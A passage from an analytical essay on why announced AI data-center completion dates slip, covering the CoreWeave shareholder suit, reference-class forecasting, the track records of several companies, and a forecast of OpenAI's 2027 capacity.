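Earnings calls start with a standard disclaimer because executives who make a forecast aloud can refer listeners to written warnings. On its November 2025 call, CoreWeave (2025) referred investors to the warnings in its press release and quarterly report.

The safe harbor doesn't cover statements of present fact, because Congress defined a forecast as a projection, a plan or the assumptions behind one. A warning that helps investors allow for an uncertain future doesn't help them with a fact the company could have checked, such as how many buildings are running. For statements of present fact, investors generally need to prove only that the speaker was reckless. Courts have also rejected warnings that something might go wrong when it already had.

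The safe harbor excludes statements made in an initial public offering, which gives companies a reason to be careful in an S-1. The Act also doesn't require a company to update a forecast, so a company can give an early date, attach a warning, and say nothing as the date becomes unrealistic, as long as it doesn't repeat a claim it knows to be false.

### The lawsuit over CoreWeave's delays

Masaitis, a CoreWeave shareholder, filed his suit in federal court in New Jersey on 12 January 2026. He wants to represent everyone who bought the company's securities between 28 March and 15 December 2025. He alleges that CoreWeave and three executives overstated its ability to meet demand and hid how much it depended on a single data center supplier. No court has ruled that these allegations are true.

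The case rests mainly on what CoreWeave knew when it raised its forecast in August 2025. Masaitis cites a December Wall Street Journal article that said heavy rain and wind had delayed work at Denton by about 60 days. It also said Core Scientific had been flagging delays since February, partly because of design changes. CoreWeave cut its forecast in November, and its shares fell 16% the next day.

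Core Scientific's warnings also help the defense, because they were public and investors could have read them. CoreWeave's executives had repeatedly described the shortage of powered shells, too. And the reduced revenue forecast was still higher than the one CoreWeave gave in May:

| Forecast for 2025 revenue | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $4.9–5.1 billion | $5.00 billion |
| August 2025 | $5.15–5.35 billion | $5.25 billion |
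| November 2025 | $5.05–5.15 billion | $5.10 billion |

Masaitis argues that the executives had a motive, since they sold more than 6.6 million shares for over $637 million during the period. They received an average of about $97 a share, less than the stock's $105.52 close just before the November fall. The complaint doesn't include the dates of the sales, so it doesn't show that they came shortly before bad news.

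Intrator's description of the delay may be harder to defend. On the November call he described a problem at "one data center", but CoreWeave's finance chief soon referred to a single *provider*, which could have several late sites. The next day, on CNBC, Intrator again said the delay was at one data center, then corrected himself when the interviewer objected. The number of late sites is a present fact, so the safe harbor probably doesn't protect that statement. But he corrected it quickly, and he made it after the company had cut its forecast, so it can't have misled people who bought shares earlier.

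The main case still seems to be at an early stage, with no apparent public ruling as of early December 2026 on whether it can go ahead. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave (2026) wrote that the claims were "without merit" and that it hadn't set aside money for a material loss. On 1 April, a judge combined three related suits that shareholders had brought on the company's behalf.

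### Deadlines with a price

Contracts can make lateness expensive in a way that securities law doesn't. According to Dina (2026), in *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’*, Nscale disclosed that Anthropic can leave their $45 billion agreement if Nscale doesn't secure financing for the West Virginia building by a set deadline. At the time of its filings, Nscale hadn't secured the money to build or equip the building. 정, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic might also be able to leave if Nscale hands over the building late.

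That would be a severe penalty, since the agreement makes up more than 40% of Nscale's contracted revenue. Even if Anthropic stayed, a delay would postpone a lot of income, since $45 billion spread evenly over six years is $625 million a month. Nscale's payments from four earlier contracts, worth up to about $44.6 billion, also depend on delivery and service, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026).

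Lenders also set deadlines. CoreWeave has an $8.5 billion loan on which repayments can start sooner if a site misses its delivery requirements. The company might then have to start repaying the money before the chips it borrowed for bring in any revenue.

Penalties like these give a builder good reason to finish on time. They don't necessarily make its public dates more accurate, because they apply to the date in the contract, which is usually secret and may be later than the one in the press release. When Oracle denied delays in December 2025, it referred only to sites needed for its contractual commitments. The thesis researchers noticed a similar difference between students' expected finish dates and their deadlines. Students reported finishing about two-thirds of their projects later than they had expected, but about three-quarters on the day of the deadline.

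Customers may also choose not to enforce a penalty. CoreWeave's customer at Denton, for example, accepted late delivery. When computing capacity is scarce, a customer who leaves a late project may wait even longer for another. Suppliers can soften the consequences too. Nvidia, which has invested in Nscale and sells the chips, was in talks in October to guarantee debt for the West Virginia building. If Nscale stopped paying for construction, Nvidia would temporarily take charge of the building and help sell it and find another customer.

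### Which explanation fits AI clusters

No single explanation accounts for the evidence, partly because the first announcement and the later silence seem to have different causes.

Honest optimism is the best-supported explanation for why the first announced date tends to be early, and customers probably make the problem worse by choosing whoever promises the earliest date. Companies have spent their own money as if they believed their schedules. Meta put up tents that may stand idle for almost two years because a gas plant isn't ready, and CoreWeave bought equipment that then had to wait for buildings. Forecasts also improve as the remaining work becomes more routine. Oracle came within two percentage points of its 90-day forecast for Abilene, while Crusoe missed its original date for the campus by about four months. This improvement isn't decisive evidence of honest optimism, because a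 company that exaggerated at first would also have to become more accurate as the deadline approached.

Deliberate choices matter more once a project is in trouble. Oracle asked its New Mexico landlord for relief in case of delay while telling the press that the project was on schedule. DataOne called a delivery imminent when half the building still lacked its chillers. Both companies had information that they left out of their public statements, but neither case shows that the original date was dishonest.

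Internal schedules would be the best evidence of whether a company was optimistic or deceitful, but companies almost never publish them. The CoreWeave suit could make some public, though under the 1995 Act the shareholders generally can't demand internal documents until a judge decides that the case may proceed.

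## Turning an announced date into an estimate

Outsiders who want a realistic date for a cluster have to correct the public one. The standard method is reference-class forecasting, which predicts how a project will go from the results of similar past projects instead of from its own plan. It has four steps:

1. Choose a group of comparable past projects (the reference class), including those that went badly.
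2. Work out how late each one was, as a share of its planned duration, and rank the results.
3. Decide where the new project belongs in that range. Without specific information, use the middle.
4. Adjust for evidence about this particular project, such as a working grid connection or a missing permit.

The order matters because people who start from the plan and then look for problems tend to stay too close to the plan.

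### Official allowances for optimism

The British government requires its planners to make this kind of correction. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* lists how much time to add to the schedules of different types of project. The upper figures are the average overruns of past public projects, measured from an early business case, so they describe a typical project, not a worst case.

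| Type of project | Time to add | A 12-month schedule becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard building | 1–4% | 12.1–12.5 months |
| Non-standard building | 2–39% | 12.2–16.7 months |
| Equipment or development | 10–54% | 13.2–18.5 months |

An AI cluster is partly a building and partly a very large equipment order, so it's unclear which row applies. The upper correction is two weeks or six and a half months, depending on the row. Flyvbjerg's *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004) gave Britain's transport department more specific guidance, because a narrower class of projects usually gives a better forecast.

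The Treasury also explains how to reduce the allowance as a project advances. In its *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a £100 million project starts with a cost allowance of £66 million. The planners then spend £10 million on a measure that fully prevents a £30 million risk, which raises the budget to £110 million and lowers the allowance to £36 million. Similarly, the allowance for a cluster could be reduced once it has a working grid connection, but not just because an executive is confident.

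HM Treasury tells planners to use its general figures only if their own organization has no records to use instead. Very few records are available for gigawatt clusters. The Abilene campus overran Crusoe's schedule by about 26%, while New Carlisle and Colossus 2 overran Epoch AI's projections by 58% and 92%. With those overruns, a project scheduled for 12 months would take about 15, 19 or 23 months. Three cases are too few to show how often sites finish on time, but they suggest that the Treasury's 4% for standard buildings is much too low for these clusters.

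### How long a build takes

Typical construction times help check a deadline, because a builder is unlikely to miss it by much if the remaining work normally takes less time than is left. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) covers 138 US projects due in 2025, with a combined capacity of 9 GW. SynMax measured the time from land clearing to the first structures, and from there to the end of construction. The median build was five months shorter than SynMax's older baseline, and large projects were about as fast as small ones, or faster.

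SynMax doesn't give the build times themselves, so the five months can't simply be subtracted from another firm's figure. Sightline's usual range is 12 to 18 months. If that range describes older projects, subtracting five months gives 7 to 13 months, and most sites would seem able to meet a 12-month deadline comfortably. But if the range already reflects recent projects, subtracting five months would count the improvement twice.

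The finding about size is also weak evidence about a gigawatt campus, because the average project in the study was only about 65 MW and SynMax left extreme delays and unusually fast builds out of its medians. The sites that have reached 1 GW of facility power took longer than 12 months from land clearing. Colossus 2 took between 13 and 16 months, New Carlisle about 25 and Abilene about 29. These are all recent builds, so their times already reflect any general improvement in speed.

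### A gigawatt due in twelve months

Suppose a company announces that a site with 1 GW of facility power will be fully operational in 12 months. The estimate depends mostly on what is already at the site.

#### Land only

A full gigawatt has almost no chance of being ready within twelve months of crews starting to clear the land. Twelve months after clearing began, Colossus 2, which started with an existing building, had about 335 MW of facility power. Abilene, New Carlisle and the Stargate sites in Shackelford and Milam counties had none, so the average of the five was 67 MW.

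SynMax's cohort count supports a similar estimate. The company says 99% of the capacity with a reported date before SynMax's earliest estimate didn't come online in time. Building a gigawatt on bare land in 12 months would be faster than at any of the three sites that have reached that size, so a 1% chance of meeting that deadline is reasonable. If crews haven't started clearing the land, the site may never be built.

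#### Buildings up

The best comparison for a site with finished shells but no working chips is how much capacity large sites add in a year once construction is well advanced. Epoch's records for early November 2025 and early November 2026 give a rough figure for each of the five sites it expected to reach a gigawatt. The table converts IT power to facility power at Epoch's default ratios and shows a range for the two sites where the right ratio is unclear.

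| Site | IT power, November 2025 | IT power, November 2026 | Facility power added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 103 MW | 824 MW | 1,009 MW |
| Colossus 2 | 239 MW | 946 MW | 990 MW |
| New Carlisle | 398 MW | 1,037 MW | 767 MW |
| Prometheus | 76 MW | 471 MW (end of August) | 474–553 MW |
| Fayetteville | 321 MW | 636 MW | 378–441 MW |

The sites added about 720–750 MW on average. Only Abilene added a full gigawatt, though Colossus 2 fell short by a negligible amount. Counting one or both of them out of five sites suggests a 20–40% chance of adding a gigawatt. Abilene is also the closest match, because Crusoe topped out its last building in November 2025 and Epoch estimates that the campus was fully operational about a year later.

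The average could be somewhat too low. Fayetteville had little left to add because the finished site is smaller than Epoch expected, and the Prometheus figure is two months old. But some of the buildings at these sites were further along than an empty shell in November 2025, which raises the average.

#### Cooling installed

Once the chillers are in place, the remaining work is mostly installing chips and connecting power. Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene looked complete in late March 2026 and were operating about two months later, although they still lacked some of their chips in June. Twelve months should therefore be plenty for this work. The main risk is a lack of power, which left Meta's tents at Prometheus idle.

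Nobody has published a rate for sites at this stage, so the chance has to be a judgment. If 85% of such sites finish on time and the rest have half of their capacity working, the expected capacity is:

0.85 × 1,000 MW + 0.15 × 500 MW = 925 MW

| State of the site | Chance of the full gigawatt on time | Expected capacity at the deadline | Measured or estimated from records | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
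| Land only | About 1% | 0–70 MW | Capacity at five sites a year after clearing; SynMax's 99% | That a gigawatt site does no better than SynMax's smaller ones |
| Buildings up | 20–40% | About 750 MW | Capacity that five sites added in a year | That a site with no chips running would add as much |
| Cooling installed | About 85% | About 925 MW | Time from finished buildings to operation at Abilene | The 85%, and half the capacity when a site is late |

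The expected capacity is an average over many possible outcomes, so the chance of getting the entire gigawatt is more useful to someone who needs all of it. If the buildings are already up, a company that can use whatever is ready would have, on average, about three-quarters of the promised capacity, but a company planning a single training run that needs every chip would more likely than not have to wait.

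These numbers also apply only if the date is a year away. A company with its cooling installed would usually name an earlier date. The closest record for a short deadline is Oracle's 90-day forecast for Abilene. Oracle delivered 33 of the 35 percentage points it had promised, or 94%.

### Whether the speaker matters

A satellite image can change the estimate from almost nothing to almost a gigawatt. A speaker's record of meeting deadlines would have to be very good or very bad to change it as much, and most speakers have made too few clear, dated promises to establish a record.

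Elon Musk has the longest public record of deadlines, and the worst part of it concerns Dojo, a supercomputer that his car company Tesla designed around its own chip. In June 2023, Tesla published a chart of its future computing power. According to TechCrunch's *Tesla’s Dojo, a timeline*, the chart projected that Tesla would be among the world's five largest owners of computing power by about February 2024 and would reach 100 exaflops (100 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second) by October 2024. Byrne's *Tesla Dojo Opens for AI Training* reported a plan for 13 exaflops in 2023 and 100 by the end of 2024, and equated 100 exaflops with more than 25,000 H100 chips.

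Dojo fell far short of that. XPU.pub's *Tesla Dojo Loses Mojo* (2025) reports that production of the first version began a year after the original public target and that Tesla deployed only a small amount of it. In August 2025, Musk shut the project down and called the second version "an evolutionary dead end". Weeks earlier, he had expected a second Dojo cluster to be operating "at scale" in 2026, according to BusinessGhana's *Elon Musk confirms shutdown of Tesla Dojo an evolutionary dead end*. The chart covered Tesla's total computing power, so Tesla could still have met the target by buying Nvidia chips.

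Over the same period, Musk's company xAI built Colossus 1 with Nvidia chips and probably had about 100,000 of them working by September 2024. By Byrne's conversion, that is up to four times the computing power Tesla had projected for the following month. Musk was therefore behind both one of the industry's worst misses and one of its fastest builds. Dojo depended on a new chip, as the Aurora supercomputer did, while Colossus 1 used one already in mass production. A forecaster in 2023 would have done better to compare Dojo with other machines that relied on untested chips than with Musk's other promises.

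The table counts the dated promises about computing capacity whose outcomes are reasonably clear. Plans that a company dropped count as broken promises. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for the long-run success rate behind each count, calculated as if every promise were independent.

| Speaker | Promises | Kept | Possible long-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's companies | 6 | 1 | 0.4–64% |
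| OpenAI and its partners | 5 | 2 | 5–85% |
| Hyperscalers | 1 | 1 | 2.5–100% |
| Neoclouds and their builders | 5 | 0 | 0–52% |

Four of the six promises by Musk's companies concern Dojo: the start of production, the top-five ranking, the 100 exaflops and the second cluster. The other two are 200,000 chips at Colossus 1, which arrived roughly when Musk said they would, and 1.5 GW at Colossus 2 by April 2026, a target that was missed. Among OpenAI and its partners, Crusoe met its dates for first power at Abilene and for the first 200 MW, the second with only a week to spare. The group's missed targets are the full Abilene campus, Oracle's 90-day forecast and the 100,000 chips in Norway.

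The only hyperscaler promise is Meta's date for bringing Prometheus online, because Microsoft and Amazon avoided naming comparable dates for their largest sites. The neocloud row includes DataOne's three dates for Nebius, Nscale's date for Loughton and Core Scientific's target of 250 MW for CoreWeave by the end of 2025. Core Scientific almost certainly missed it. Its Denton site had only 67 MW of IT power in use at the end of the year and 131 MW by late February, according to Epoch AI.

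This table doesn't justify ranking the speakers, because every row is consistent with a long-run rate of one in three. The promises also aren't independent. One failed chip accounts for most of Musk's misses, and one building accounts for most of the neoclouds' misses. Journalists and analysts write more about failures than about projects that finish on time. A simple count also treats Oracle's two-percentage-point miss at Abilene the same as the abandoned plan in Norway.

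Projects by the same company can also differ a lot. Meta had the fastest build in SynMax's study of 138 projects, with the first structures up eight weeks after land clearing began, but its 11 projects overall took longer than the industry average. SynMax concluded that the construction method mattered more than the company.

### The case against heavy discounting

Recent experience with AI forecasts is a good reason to hesitate before cutting every announcement in half because of Dojo and Loughton. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and the general public had expected far too little progress. For example, superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic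 would reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July.

Todd's forecasts were mostly about what AI models could do and how much they would earn, so they aren't direct evidence about construction. A better training method can improve a model in weeks, but it doesn't speed up pouring concrete or getting a pipeline approved. Todd suggests that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months, or up to three times as long. In proportion, a cluster due in 12 months would take 12 to 36 months, a range that easily covers the delays at the largest sites.

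Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did a similar exercise with AI 2027, their own scenario of very rapid AI progress, and got a slightly different result. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At those rates, 12 months of predicted progress takes 16 to 18 months. Todd quotes a more recent range of 70–90%. A forecast can therefore consistently predict events too early and still be much closer to the truth than one that expects little to happen.

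For clusters, the strongest case against a large discount comes from sites that are already well advanced. In October 2026, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) responded in *Datacenters 2027* to an investor who doubted SemiAnalysis's forecast of 43 GW of new capacity in 2027 and guessed 25 GW. They wrote that 40 campuses alone, with more than 24 GW due in 2027, were already at an advanced stage of construction, and that most had their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment in place. If that capacity arrives on time, the investor would be right only if all other sites under construction worldwide added less than 1 GW.

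This is still a forecast, and some of the 24 GW may lack power or chips. But in the worked example, sites at this stage also have a high chance of finishing within a year. Even if the 40 campuses delivered only 92.5% of their promised capacity, they would provide about 22 GW, so a guess of 25 GW for the whole market looks too low.

Outsiders have already discounted company claims too heavily once in 2026. In April, SynMax wrote that companies had originally claimed nearly 600 projects and more than 30 GW for the year, but that about 200 projects and 10 GW were likely. By July, it expected 14–16 GW in the US, 40–60% more than in April, though the two forecasts may not cover exactly the same projects. The right discount depends on how far along the site is. It should be very large for speculative projects on empty land and much smaller for a campus with its chillers installed.

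### How sites can be late while totals keep growing

The largest AI sites have also grown quickly despite their delays. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the record for IT power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, growing by a factor of 2.3 each year. The record for computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, doubled faster, about every seven months by Epoch AI's estimate, partly because newer chips do more work with the same power.

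Delays don't necessarily slow this growth. If every site is late by the same amount, the whole curve moves to the right without becoming less steep:

Actual capacity = planned capacity × 2.3^(−slip in years)

| Slip at every site | Capacity at any given date, compared with the plan | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.3 times |
| 4 months | 76% | 2.3 times |
| 6 months | 66% | 2.3 times |
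| 12 months | 43% | 2.3 times |

If every cluster started running four months late, the industry would always have about a quarter less capacity than planned, but its capacity would still grow at the planned rate. Growth would slow only if the delays got longer. A forecast that extends the past trend in running capacity needs no discount for ordinary delays, because the trend already includes them.

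One site can also make up for another's delay. In March 2026, when Colossus 2 had still not reached the gigawatt Musk had announced, New Carlisle set the record with 910 MW. In SynMax's cohort count, projects missing from the list likewise made up for late ones. Chip sales follow the same pattern, because a supplier can often send the chips elsewhere if one building is late, even though the intended customer has to wait. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

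The ten-month doubling time is uncertain because Epoch fitted it to only six records, two of which New Carlisle set by beating its own earlier record. When Epoch varied the dates and power estimates within their likely errors, annual growth ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 times. The latest data point is also below the trend. The record rose from 237 MW in August 2024 to 1,037 MW in October 2026, doubling about every 12 months.

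The sites planned for 2028 are further behind the trend. Epoch expects the three that would set new records that year to have only about half the power needed to match the trend, even if they open on time. Epoch calls this weak evidence of a slowdown because the sample is small and the power and date estimates are uncertain. But the trend can't be used to defend a particular company's 2028 date, since the industry's plans already fall short of it.

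### A forecast of OpenAI's capacity in 2027

An independent forecast of OpenAI's capacity shows how these corrections work for a whole company. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI would have about 2.2 GW operational at the end of 2027. It used OpenAI's announcements mainly as a list of sites, then considered how much of each site builders could finish by that date.

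| Site | FutureSearch's estimate for the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| Abilene | 1.2 GW |
| Shackelford County | 0.2–0.5 GW |
| Milam County | 0.2–0.5 GW |
| United Arab Emirates | At least 0.2 GW |
| Argentina | 0.1 GW |
| Total | 1.9–2.5 GW |

FutureSearch doesn't publish this sum, but the middle of the range is exactly its 2.2 GW figure. It counted all of Abilene, where the buildings were up, and only a first phase of the Texas sites where work had recently begun. That is sensible, and the figure for Abilene, the largest part, has held up well. Epoch estimates that Abilene had about 1.15 GW of facility power by November 2026.

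However, FutureSearch underestimated the construction time available at two of the newer sites. It wrote that OpenAI had announced five new US sites in May 2026, which would leave 19 months until the end of 2027. It compared this with a usual construction time of 18 to 36 months and concluded that only the fastest sites could contribute. But crews began clearing land at Shackelford in August 2025 and at Milam that September, so builders there have 27 or 28 months. Both sites could therefore be finished in time, based on FutureSearch's range.

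Evidence from the sites also supports a low number. Epoch expects three of Shackelford's ten buildings to be operational in 2027, which is about 0.4 GW if the buildings are equal in size. It expects nothing at Milam until the end of 2028. These figures lower the total to about 1.9 GW. Oracle's sites in New Mexico, Michigan and Wisconsin could add some capacity if Oracle keeps to its guidance of first deliveries in 2027, but FutureSearch's estimate doesn't include a separate amount for them.

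The total depends more on what counts as OpenAI's capacity than on any of these adjustments. FutureSearch says it's unclear whether to include computing that OpenAI rents from Microsoft and CoreWeave. Microsoft's Fayetteville site alone, which the two companies share, has about 0.8–0.9 GW of facility power. If even half of that counts, 2.2 GW is probably too low.
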